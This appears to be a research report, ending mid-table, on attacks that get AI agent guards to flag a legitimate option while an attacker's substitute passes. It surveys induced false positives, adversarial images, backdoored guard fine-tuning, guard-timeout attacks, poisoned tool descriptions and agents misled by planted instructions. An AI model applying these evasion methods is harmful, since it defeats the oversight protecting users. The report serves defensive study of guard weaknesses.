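# Attacks that get a legitimate option flagged while a substitute passes the guard

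## The guard, its threshold and the attacker's two aims

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, opening documents, installing software and calling outside services. At most steps it has several options, and whoever provides an option often gains if the agent chooses it. Much of what the agent reads comes from people its owner doesn't know, some of whom write text intended to mislead it. Developers therefore add a guard, which is a model or classifier that screens content or actions before the agent uses them and flags whatever looks unsafe.

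In a two-sided attack, the attacker tries to make the guard flag a legitimate option and pass the attacker's own, worse option, so that the agent chooses the worse one. A candidate is any option the agent could choose. The target is the legitimate candidate that the attacker wants flagged, and the substitute is the attacker's own candidate. Researchers have tested parts of such an attack separately, but there appears to be no published experiment that tests the whole attack. The case for taking it seriously therefore depends on the results for the separate parts.

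### How an agent chooses, and where the guard sits

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, describe a two-step procedure for choosing a tool. Every tool in a library has a document with its name, a description and technical specifications. A retriever (a search component) turns the user's task and each tool document into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and keeps the few documents closest to the task. The language model then reads the task and those documents in a single prompt and names one tool. It has not run any of the tools at that point, so it chooses based on the text, mostly the name and description. An agent that starts by searching for a software package, a web page or a seller's offer probably works in much the same way, reading a shortlist and picking from it.

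Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four places along this path where a guard can sit: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. When an agent looks for a package to install, the tool response contains the listings and the tool call contains the decision to install, so a guard could flag a candidate at those two points.

Developers can easily leave the candidates unguarded. According to *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's agent toolkit checks user input only for the first agent in a chain, and runs tool checks only on the function tools the developer attached them to. The toolkit's built-in shell tool bypasses the tool checks, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, so they don't cover a package that an agent installs through that shell. If no guard reads the candidates, the attacker doesn't have to get the substitute past one, but also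 can't use one to get the legitimate option flagged.

The two-sided attack also requires a guard that judges candidates one by one, or an agent that opens them one by one. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, which describes a commercial screening service, gives the example of a model's answer that contains one link to a known phishing site. The service blocks the entire answer. If a guard treated a search result with three packages that way, a flag on the target would also block the substitute, and the attacker would gain nothing.

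### From a score to a flag

Many guards score how unsafe an item looks and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold set by the developer. For example, OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* documents a detector for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The developer picks a minimum confidence between 0 and 1 for flagging text. In the sample result, the confidence is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.7, so the detector flags the text. With a confidence of 0.69, the same text would have passed.

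Other products use coarser scales. Google Cloud's service sorts its findings into low, medium and high confidence and lets the developer choose the level at which flagging begins. Microsoft's filters for violent or hateful content grade severity rather than confidence. All of these products turn a graded judgement into a yes or no at a threshold the developer sets, so two items that differ very little can get opposite results. In OpenAI's detector, a language model reads the text and generates the confidence score along with the verdict, so the score is not a measurement in the way a file's size is.

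Depending on the software around the guard, a flag either removes the option (a blocking flag) or warns the agent and leaves the choice to it (an advisory flag).

OpenAI's developer guides describe several variants under those two headings. According to the guides, a tool guardrail can allow the call, reject the content or throw an error. If it rejects the content, the toolkit skips the call or replaces the tool's output with a message, and the run continues. An error halts the run. Of the two blocking results, rejection suits a two-sided attacker because the agent has lost one option but still has a job to finish and may look for another, whereas a halted run gives it no chance to choose the attacker's substitute.

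(The word "blocking" has a second use in the same guides. There it also describes a check that finishes before the main model starts, as opposed to one that runs alongside it. That is a matter of timing, and it is separate from whether the flag removes anything.)

Advisory flags take more work to set up, because developers mostly have to add the step that passes the warning to the agent. In a related OpenAI library, which includes the jailbreak detector, a flag stops execution by default, but OpenAI's *Tripwires* shows how a developer can suppress the stop. The run then continues, and the application can read the flag and either pass the warning to the model, which makes the flag advisory in the sense used here, or do nothing. Google Cloud's "Inspect only" mode logs the finding and lets the content through, so the agent acts as if there were no flag. Microsoft offers an annotate-only action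 for models, but for agents, whose guardrails are still in preview, the only action is to annotate and block.

OpenAI's guide also gives the option of pausing the run until a person approves or rejects the proposed action. That person then makes the choice but may know no more about the candidates than the agent does.

### Two errors, and an older taxonomy

A guard can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or fail to flag a harmful one (a false negative). Both errors happen without any attacker. In OpenAI's own benchmark, gpt-4.1-mini, the default model for its jailbreak detector, has a recall of zero at a 1% false-positive rate, meaning that it caught none of the attacks when false alarms were held that low.

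An induced false positive is a flag that an attacker deliberately causes on a harmless item. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) defines this formally for guards that screen users' requests to a language model. It writes f(m) = 1 when the guard marks a request m as unsafe and f(m) = 0 when it does not. Each request combines the user's own words with a prompt template, and the attacker alters only the template. The attack works if the guard then rejects (1) a safe request that it used to pass (0). The paper's ideal attacker achieves this for every safe request in a set. A two-sided attacker needs only one item flagged, but also needs a way to change what the guard reads about somebody else's product.

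The word "harmless" matters in that definition. If the attacker plants openly dangerous instructions in the target's page, the guard is right to flag the page, even if the product behind it is sound. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the added text to be short and not unsafe in meaning, or at least far in meaning from known unsafe content. The line between correct and false flags is not sharp. An attacker has no reason to care about the difference, but it matters to anyone measuring the guard's error rate.

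The idea that false alarms can serve an attacker is older than language models. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learned filters such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. It separates attackers who corrupt the training data from those who only send inputs to a finished classifier, and attacks on one chosen item from attacks on a broad class. It also separates integrity attacks, which get harmful input through as false negatives, from availability attacks, which deny service, usually through false positives.

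One of their examples is close to the subject of this report. An unscrupulous merchant wants a filter to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store as if it were an intrusion. The merchant needs only this false positive, because nobody suspects the merchant's own store and nothing harmful has to get past the filter. They also describe an attack by Chung and Mok on a system that generated its own rules against computer worms. The attack used crafted traffic that imitated visits to one resource, and the system learned to block legitimate visitors to it.

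That attack worked through what the system learned. Barreno and colleagues found that availability attacks against the learning components of finished systems were uncommon. They reasoned that someone who only wants to deny service, and cannot touch the training, usually has easier means, such as flooding a server. This makes sense if the goal is an outage, but it is less convincing for an attacker who wants a different option chosen. An outage at a rival's server does not help the attacker's own candidate pass a guard, while getting the rival's option flagged at the moment of choice at least sends the agent back to the remaining candidates.

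In the terms of the 2010 taxonomy, a two-sided attack is an availability attack on the target and an integrity attack on behalf of the substitute, both against the same classifier. Other sources define these two classes differently, so the names of the two errors are safer to use. In an earlier version of the taxonomy, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) reserved "availability" for attacks that cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an availability breakdown as disrupted access to a service and an integrity violation as forcing a model into predictions that suit the adversary. By that wording, a false flag on one chosen package looks like an integrity violation, since the guard keeps running and returns the answer the attacker wanted.

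### The attack in three conditions

Write s(x) for the guard's score on an item x, and t for the threshold. Let T₀ be the target as its makers published it, T the target after the attacker has altered what the guard reads about it, and S the substitute. At the start the guard passes the target, so s(T₀) < t. The attack succeeds when all of the following hold:

- Flag: s(T) ≥ t, although T is still harmless.
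- Pass: s(S) < t.
- Pick: the agent chooses S.

This notation is a frame for comparing separate findings, and no single study supplies it. It shows that the chance of all the conditions holding together cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, so a high success rate for any one condition is only an upper bound on the success rate of the whole attack.

The substitute can sometimes pass without a false negative. If it is harmless and merely worse or more expensive than the target, a perfectly accurate guard will let it through, and the attacker is in the same position as the merchant. The attack is harder and more dangerous when a working guard should stop the substitute.

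The example of that case used from here on is invented, as are its numbers. A user asks an agent to convert a folder of files, and a search returns three packages. The guard scores each package separately against a threshold of 0.50.

| Candidate | Score before the attack | Flag at 0.50? | Score the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: a sound, legitimate converter | 0.10 | No | 0.50 or more |
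| Third option: another honest converter | 0.20 | No | Any |
| Substitute, as plainly described | 0.85 | Yes | Below 0.50 |

"As plainly described" means that the substitute's listing states what the package really does, for instance that it converts files and also sends copies to an outside server. With these scores, the guard correctly flags only the substitute, and the agent chooses between two honest converters. The attacker has to raise the target's score by at least 0.40 and lower the substitute's by more than 0.35.

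Even if the attacker gets the legitimate option flagged and the substitute past the guard, the agent may choose the third option, which still scores 0.20 and has no flag. The attack would then benefit an honest competitor. Fooling the guard twice therefore does not ensure that the agent picks the substitute, and the pick condition needs separate evidence.

### Three simpler attacks

Zhang and colleagues study denial of service, where the attacker succeeds as soon as the guard refuses the user's request. This attack involves no substitute, so their experiments provide evidence about the flag condition but not about the other two.

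"Evasion" here means only getting an input past the guard. NIST uses the word more broadly, for any altered input that changes a deployed model's prediction to one the attacker wants, which would also cover an induced false positive. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter accepts it needs nothing more, because the message is now in the inbox. A package that passes a guard, by contrast, has only joined a shortlist and still has to be chosen.

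Promotion makes an option more attractive so that the agent picks it, and leaves the guard alone. Shi and colleagues built an attack of this type. Their attacker, who cannot see the users' wording, the retriever, the model or the rival tools, publishes a tool whose document is written to get it shortlisted and then chosen. They prepared the document with one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested it on another, GPT-4o. On MetaTool, a benchmark for tool choice, the agent chose the malicious tool in 96.43% of attempts, and the attack did not need to get any rival flagged.

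If promotion alone works that well, an attacker has little reason to go after the target as well when no guard stands between the listing and the agent. Getting the target flagged is more useful when a guard catches pushy descriptions or the agent has good reasons to prefer the target. The figure is for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and may not carry over to current models.

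## How a legitimate option gets flagged

A seller who wants a rival's product flagged usually can't edit the rival's page and doesn't run the guard. But researchers have found several ways to push a harmless item over a guard's threshold without either kind of access, starting with spam filters in 2008. Their experiments cover the flag condition but not the other two.

### A spam filter that discarded one chosen message

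In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. Their example of what they call a focused attack is a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. After the filter trains on that spam, an honest bid containing the same names looks like spam too.

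It works because of the way the filter scores words. Suppose the training mail contains N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones, and that N_S(w) and N_H(w) of these contain the word w. The word's raw spam score is then

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)).

Suppose the inbox holds 2,500 legitimate messages and 2,500 spam messages, and a rival's name occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. The name scores 0. If the contractor sends 100 spam messages containing the name and the filter trains on them, the score rises to 0.83. SpamBayes smooths these word scores and combines the most informative ones into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

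The attacker only needs to be able to send mail that the filter will later train on. In the experiments, the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and every attack message entered the training data labelled as spam. That label was correct, so a user who sorted the mail by hand would have helped the attack.

Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and used a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, to either spam or unsure. A well-informed attacker removed the target from the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the figure was 32%. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so it is not quite clear how much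 mail the larger effects required.)

One defence they tried was to train small filters with and without each new message, then reject the message if including it increased errors. This caught every message from a cruder attack, which filled spam with a whole dictionary to make the filter generally unreliable, and it raised no false alarms. But it could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets a single email that has not arrived yet, so the damage may not show up in any test on existing mail. Someone who monitors only a guard's overall error rate would have the same trouble noticing that one product has started to get flagged.

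The experiments did not test whether the contractor's own bid would still arrive. According to the paper, bids may follow a common template, which makes the attack easier to write. But if the attack messages include the template's standard phrases, those phrases will also count against the contractor's bid.

### Ways to reach the target's score

Many current guards are trained before deployment and don't learn from each user's traffic, so an attacker often has to influence what the guard reads rather than how it is trained. The table lists the main routes, with invented examples for the file converter from the previous section.

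| Route | Example | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown with the target | A review on the converter's listing that the guard reads together with the description | Permission to post there, or control of some component that assembles the guard's input |
| Altered copies in circulation | A screenshot that looks normal to people but not to the guard | A way to get the target's makers or users to adopt the altered copy |
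| Corrupted training data or false reports | Repeated reports that the converter is malware | A path into the data that the guard's developer trains on |
| A guard that runs out of time | Text in the converter's repository that keeps the guard busy | Permission to add the text, a guard that writes out its reasoning, and a system that blocks by default when time runs out |

These routes matter when the attacker has only a little influence over what surrounds the product. An attacker with full control of the target's page or code doesn't need them and could ruin the product directly.

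### Text shown with the target

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closest to the first route, although their attacker needs unusual access to add text to a prompt template on the user's own computer. The researchers suggest that an attacker could do this by exploiting a software flaw that lets outsiders write files, offering a malicious template for download, or taking over one component of an agent system.

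The tests covered both white-box attacks, in which the attacker can inspect the model's parameters while preparing the text, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Llama Guard 3 (Meta's open guard model) and GPT-4o date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older. Each figure below is the share of safe prompts that the model refused, averaged over 20 runs. The ranges cover different positions for the text and different vocabularies the attacker could use.

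| Model | Attack | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box, text at the end of the prompt | 97.4–98.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box, text at a random position | 81.8–83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 51.3–86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 15.5–52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 12.0–15.5% |

In the settings where the attack worked best, about 30 to 50 characters of added text were enough to block more than 97% of safe prompts on Llama Guard 3. The flags would be partly deserved if the added text contained offensive words. But when Zhang and colleagues barred the attacker from using a list of toxic words in one setting, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time on Llama Guard 3 and 81.3% of the time on the original Llama Guard. Across the tests, the newer Llama Guard 3 was easier to trigger than the original.

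The position of the text also matters. Someone who posts a review doesn't choose where it appears in the guard's input, so the random-position figures are probably the better guide for a two-sided attack. The attack also worked better on short prompts than on long ones. If the same holds for listings, and the guard reads the added text and the listing as one item, a package with a two-line description is more exposed than one with a long manual.

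GPT-4o's low figures are harder to interpret because it was tested as a chat model that refuses some requests itself, whereas Llama Guard is a separate model used only as a guard. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that models which reason step by step attend less to meaningless text, but GPT-4o is a poor test of this because it does not normally reason at length before answering. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and the worst results for Llama Guard 3 also comes from the black-box attacker's more limited access. On black-box attacks alone, Llama Guard 3 was still several times easier to trigger.

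They then tested two existing defences against the white-box attack. One makes random changes to the input before the guard reads it, and the other adds text optimised to resist attacks. Both lowered the attack's success rate but made the guard too inaccurate to be practical. It caught fewer than 30% of unsafe prompts and flagged more than 10% of safe prompts even without an attack. A two-sided attacker would benefit overall, because a guard that misses more than 70% of unsafe content is much less likely to stop the substitute.

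### Altered copies in circulation

An attacker who can't write next to the target may be able to supply something that the target's makers or users pick up themselves. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this with pictures in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. (A different team built the tool-promotion attack in the previous section.) Their attacker makes tiny changes to ordinary photographs and posts them on image-sharing sites or social media. When a user downloads one and submits it with a request, the guard rejects the request as a policy violation.

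The attacker has full access to the guard's parameters but doesn't know what the user will write. Not knowing the text makes the attack harder because this kind of guard classifies the picture and text together. The researchers took 100 pictures from each of two public collections, kept those that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe, and wrote ten realistic requests for each picture, such as asking to edit or share it. The attacker did not see these requests while preparing the pictures.

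The tests covered four guards: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. When the attacker could shift each colour value by up to 16 of its 255 steps, between 75.6% and 85.9% of attempts produced a false flag, depending on the guard and the collection. With a limit of 8 steps, the range was 70.4% to 80.6%. On prompts the attacker had used in preparation, success at the larger limit was 94.8% to 98.9%, so not knowing the user's words lowered the success rate by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, the pictures also caused false flags with no text at all in 75% to 78% of cases.

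The attacker could usually also choose which type of violation the guard reported. Shi and colleagues got Llama Guard 3 Vision to classify harmless pictures as violent crimes in 80.6% of cases and as sex-related crimes in 79.8%. For two similar categories on LLaVA-Guard, the rates were 76.7% and 77.3%. This could matter for a two-sided attack if the guard passes the category on to the agent, since a specific and serious violation may influence the agent more than a general warning.

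Ordinary image processing only partly reduced the attack's success. At the smaller limit, the success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision on one collection fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression, to 67.0% after a Gaussian blur and to 61.4% after averaging neighbouring pixels. A service that already compresses uploads would stop some of these pictures, but not most of them. The attack's main limitation is that it has to be tailored to one particular guard, as discussed in the section on shared guards.

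The hard part for a two-sided attacker is getting an altered picture into the listing of the particular package they want flagged. The competitor in the paper's scenario wants to disrupt a whole service, so they can scatter pictures and wait. Sellers who take stock photographs from public sites might use an altered one, but a two-sided attacker can't count on the right seller doing so. The attacker could also publish an altered copy of the whole listing on another site. The guard would then flag the copy, which hurts the original only if the agent finds the copy instead, or if some reputation system treats the two as the same item.

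### Training data and false reports

The spam filter was easy to corrupt because it kept learning from mail that anyone could send. A language model used as a guard normally learns from data its developer has gathered, so an attacker has to get malicious examples into that data. Zhang and colleagues consider attacks by insiders at the developer, by outside companies that do the training, and through training sets that the attacker offers for download.

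They tested this route on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets users train its models further. After training on ten examples of a harmless question being refused, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe prompts and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. They also tried a backdoor, which teaches the model to refuse only when a certain innocent-looking sentence appears. The refusal rates rose to 77.8% and 12.5%, but this test used 20 examples, so some of the increase may come from the larger number.

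A backdoor suits an attacker with one target better than general corruption does, because a guard that misjudges only items containing a particular sentence may pass every routine test. Operators would soon remove a guard that refused half of all harmless requests. But a backdoor requires the most access, because the attacker has to reach both the training data and the text that the guard reads about the target.

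False reports would require much less from an attacker. If a guard's operator retrains on complaints about packages or feeds them into a blocklist, a rival with a few accounts could report the target as malicious. In one respect this attack is stronger than the one on the spam filter, because a false report attaches the wrong label directly to the target. The messages in the spam filter attack were correctly labeled and did their damage through the words they shared with the target. The experiments described here don't test false reports, and the attack's success would depend almost entirely on whether anyone checks the reports.

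### A guard that runs out of time

Some guards write out an analysis before they produce a score, which takes time. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in pages and files that led such guards to write extremely long analyses. Their attacker can't see the guard or the user's task, and only places text in material that an agent may later read.

The system around the guard needs a rule for when no verdict arrives. Zhou and colleagues built a small online shop and gave a web agent ten shopping tasks, with a guard checking every action. The guard took 1.3 seconds per step on the clean site and 35 seconds with the planted text. They then had the system block any action the guard had not judged within 30 seconds. It blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five on the clean site. A difference of two tasks out of ten is small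 and could be luck, but the number of blocked actions is more convincing.

A timeout has the same effect on the agent as a blocking flag, but it doesn't quite fit the flag condition because the guard never returns a score. An operator who looks for false positives in the guard's verdicts will therefore miss it.

If the system allows the action when time runs out, the attack on the target fails, but unsafe actions can get through too. In the same shop, the agent then submitted a payment after ten of the guard's checks had timed out. Guards that return a score without an analysis are much less exposed to the attack. Zhou and colleagues tested one guard that had learned to give brief answers, and planted text alone did not lengthen them. To get long answers, they also had to force the guard to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

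The attack can also affect options other than its target. When several agents shared one guard, a single poisoned item occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes and delayed harmless work by 113 to 146 seconds. With a 30-second limit, such a system would probably block the other candidates along with the target, including the attacker's substitute. To get the substitute through, the attacker would need the guard to check the candidates separately or to check the substitute first.

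Another of their tests is closer to an ordinary induced false positive. They planted text in software repositories and had a coding agent work on them. The same model chose the agent's actions and rated their risk. It never rated an action as high risk in clean repositories, but with the text in a README or a configuration file, it rated some legitimate actions as medium or high risk, which would have blocked them. The text was meant to waste the guard's time, and these ratings were a side effect. The attack needed a change to only one file, which affects every agent that reads it until someone removes it.

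### Harmless items that already look suspicious

Unlike the targets described so far, many harmless items start near or above the threshold. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) examined guards that look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to give a model instructions its user never intended. Several of these guards had learned to react to single words that are common in attacks, whatever the sentence meant. One guard flagged a programmer's question about a code warning, apparently because of one everyday verb.

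To measure this, they wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three such words, and checked them with a model and by hand. For each guard, they compared the share of these sentences it passed with the share of real attacks it caught. All the guard versions are from 2024 or earlier.

| Guard | Harmless test sentences passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.88% | 97.10% |
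| Fmops | 5.60% | 93.50% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.64% | 48.60% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.61% | 53.19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.71% | 28.28% |
| InjecGuard | 87.32% | 77.39% |

PromptGuard passed three of the 339 sentences. These were difficult by design, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday traffic, but PromptGuard also passed only 27% of a more ordinary harmless sample. This makes it almost trivial for an attacker to get the legitimate option flagged. If the option's documentation already contains one of these words, a guard like PromptGuard may flag it without any attack.

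*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can lead a guard to flag harmless text. The researchers first added attack examples in unusual formats, such as tables and log files, to the training data for their own guard, then called InjecGuard and later renamed PIGuard. The guard then caught more attacks (76.0%, up from 70.2%) but passed fewer harmless sentences (64.3%, down from 75.2%). Next, they tested each entry in the guard's vocabulary on its own to find the ones it flagged without any context, had a model write 1,000 harmless texts containing those entries, and retrained the guard from scratch. It then passed 87.3% of the harmless sentences and caught slightly more attacks than before.

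A pass rate shows which side of the threshold an item falls on, but not how far it is from the threshold. The documentation for a converted version of the same guard, AgentGuard's *PIGuard onnx*, recommends raising the threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.9 because 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. This suggests that a good deal of harmless text scores between those values, although it is one developer's measurement. In the running example, the target scored 0.10, so the attacker had to add 0.40 to reach 0.5. If the converter's manual scored 0.45 because it explained how to override system settings, adding 0.05 would be enough.

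Newer guards still have this problem. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a guard that blocked 76% to 81% of harmless traffic chosen to be especially hard to judge. It also points out that Shi and colleagues found near-zero false-alarm rates on unaltered pictures because they had removed the pictures and requests that already caused false alarms. Those rates therefore don't measure how often the guards err without an attack.

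A low rate of ordinary false alarms offers little protection against an attacker. Llama Guard 3 passed 338 of the 339 harmless sentences, yet Zhang and colleagues made the same model refuse nearly every safe prompt. The comparison is loose because one test asked the model to look for prompt injection and the other for unsafe requests. It still suggests that operators can't rely on a good score on natural text as evidence that a guard will resist induced false positives.

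### How strong the assumptions are

A sceptic could object that these experiments give the attacker too much access. The best results require the guard's parameters, and most of the experiments let the attacker change something that belongs to the victim. A rival who can already do that might have no reason to attack the guard.

The assumption about parameters seems reasonable for guards such as Llama Guard and PIGuard, which anyone can download and use to prepare an attack. Shi and colleagues defend their white-box setting for this reason. The attacker still has to know or guess which guard the victim's agent uses, and an operator may have changed its instructions or trained it further. The evidence is weaker for closed models. The best black-box result on GPT-4o was 15.5%, and in that test the attacker could query the model while searching for a text that worked. A rival who can't query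 the victim's guard would have to rely on a text prepared for another model.

The objection is stronger for attacks that need control over content. Someone who can write files on the user's computer, as in the template attack, could probably install the malicious package directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a few odd words in a template are harder to notice than an outright attack on the software. That may be right if the attacker wants to annoy the user, but it is less persuasive if the attacker wants to get a substitute installed.

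But many places accept text from strangers. Package pages may have comments, shops have reviews, and open-source projects take contributions. The repository experiment by Zhou and colleagues is the most realistic in this respect, because it needs only one accepted change to a README or a configuration file. Even so, a maintainer could spot the addition, and a rival may struggle to get it accepted. Their web test is less realistic because the planted text sat in a hidden part of the shop's own page, where a reviewer normally can't write.

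A two-sided attacker also has advantages that these experiments leave out. A rival can read the target's page and pick a product whose description already looks suspicious to the guard. That should make the flag easier to obtain, perhaps much easier if the guard already over-flags. An attacker would most likely get access through a review or comment that the guard reads together with a real listing, but that route appears to be untested.

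## Why the substitute is easier to keep below the threshold

Keeping the substitute below the threshold usually takes less effort than pushing a rival's product above it, because the attacker controls the substitute. The attacker writes the whole listing and all of the code, decides when to publish, and can discard any version that the guard flags. To get the rival's product flagged, the attacker has to influence something that other people control, such as a review section, a shared picture or the guard's training data.

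This advantage comes from the attacker's access, and success rates alone don't show it. An attacker who has the guard's parameters and a place to add text, as in the white-box tests by Zhang and colleagues, may find it as easy to get the legitimate option flagged as to get the substitute passed. No experiment appears to measure how difficult each task is against the same guard, so the comparison below is based on what each requires.

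### Three kinds of substitute

How much work the attacker has to do depends on where the substitute's harm lies. The examples again use the invented file converter.

| Substitute | Example | What the guard could notice in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm visible in the text | The description tells the agent to send copies of the files to an outside server | The instruction |
| Harm in code or later behaviour | The description promises local conversion, but the code uploads the files | Nothing |
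| Lawful but worse | The converter is honest but handles only small files | Nothing harmful |

The attacker has to mislead the guard only when the harm is in the text, and some guards catch such harm fairly well. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran two prompt-injection detectors on planted reviews that contained commands to the agent. ProtectAI's classifier let through 54% of the reviews, and Lakera Guard let through 16%.

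### A filter against poisoned tool descriptions

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks hidden in the descriptions of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents find and call tools. In each of 32 test cases, a tool's description contained a harmful instruction, such as to leak data or delete files, and the user made an ordinary request. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they found evidence of the harm in the test environment, such as a new file or a server log. They ran every case five times on each of eight models. Average success rates ranged from 72.3% to 99.7%.

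They then added a filter based on Llama Guard to two of the agents.

| Agent | Attack success without filter | With filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 84.4% | −15.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0% | 99.8% | +1.8 points |

The drop for GPT-4o amounts to about five of the 32 cases. The rise for Gemini amounts to about three of 160 runs and could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the filter didn't help Gemini than that it made things worse.

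Liu and colleagues argue that such filters look for keywords or explicit malice, whereas a poisoned description presents the harmful step as something the tool needs in order to work. For Gemini, they suggest that the filter's own prompt interfered with the model's tendency to refuse. They tested neither explanation. They also report what the agents did but not how many descriptions the filter flagged, so it is unclear whether the filter passed the descriptions or flagged them without stopping the agent.

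The first explanation is plausible. *TRUSTDESC* (2026), which proposes a different defence, also argues that detectors built to find explicit malicious instructions give little protection against descriptions without overt bad intent. But a simpler possibility is that Llama Guard is the wrong guard for this task. It screens for unsafe content, and Llama Guard 3 caught only 28% of the prompt-injection attacks in Li and Liu's test. A guard trained on planted instructions might have done better.

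The benchmark is evidence only about the pass condition, because it measures whether an agent carries out a planted instruction, not whether the agent prefers the poisoned tool to a better rival. Both agents in the filter test are also well behind current models.

### Harm that the guard doesn't read

A guard that reads only a package's description gives the same score to any two packages with the same description, whatever their code does. In the running example, the substitute scored 0.85 because its listing stated that it sends files to an outside server. If the listing mentioned only the conversion, the substitute would probably score about as low as the legitimate converters. The pass would still be a false negative because the package is harmful, even though the score would be correct for the text.

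The agent has the same blind spot, because it also chooses from the description. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the two Shi-led teams in earlier sections) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. One tool was described as converting local PDF files but uploaded them to an external service.

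Many of these mismatches probably come from outdated documentation or careless writing, not from attackers. That helps an attacker, because misleading descriptions are too common to arouse suspicion.

Real attackers seem to prefer hidden harm. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. In nearly all of these, the visible skill looked harmless and the damage came from another program that it instructed the agent to install. The sample reflects a few large campaigns, so it may exaggerate how common this pattern is. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found many openly malicious skills, which described themselves with words such as "stealer", alongside 82 that hid their purpose behind legitimate functions.

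A tool may also become harmful only after the guard has screened it. A server can change what a tool does after the user has agreed to use it, and a guard that screened the tool once would have checked only the earlier version. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a formal description of this attack but notes that the cited work included no large-scale measurement, so it is hard to say how often the attack happens.

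### Lawful but worse

With a substitute that is honest but worse, the attacker has only the agent to persuade.

Ordinary sales language can be enough to change which tool a model chooses. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models a request and a pair of tool listings and required them to call one tool. Adding praise with no checkable claims to a listing raised that tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. In trials where one tool's numeric limit was too low for the task, GPT-5.4-nano chose that tool 16% of the time without the praise and 51% with it. For file management, where the task involved a 300 MB file and the worse tool had a 5 MB limit, the figures were 50% and 80%.

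But praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. The larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, also chose the inadequate tool less often, in 21% of trials with praise. The comparison between numeric and other limits was not in the study's original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

In earlier work, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when editing the description of one of two functionally identical tools led to more than ten times as much use of that tool. In shopping, *SafeGEO* (2026) reports that manipulated seller pages made a flawed product up to 83.2 points more likely to appear in an agent's top three and increased recommendations that broke one of the user's firm requirements by up to 63.8 points. Some of those pages may have gone beyond lawful advertising, since the attacks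 could change what a page claimed or left out.

These results concern the pick condition and vary widely between models. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether search agents would endorse claims from pages an attacker had published. Across 13 models, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Passing the guard easily therefore gains an attacker little against some agents. There may also be a trade-off, because a pushier listing gives a guard more to flag.

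### The two halves compared

| | Getting the target flagged | Getting the substitute passed |
|---|---|---|
| Control over content | Usually partial, such as one review or an altered copy | Complete |
| Chance to retry | Failed attempts may remain where others can see them | The attacker can drop a failed version and publish another |
| Timing | The flag has to be in force when the agent chooses | The attacker can publish long before, and change the product later |
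| Traces | A flag on a product that used to pass | One pass among thousands |

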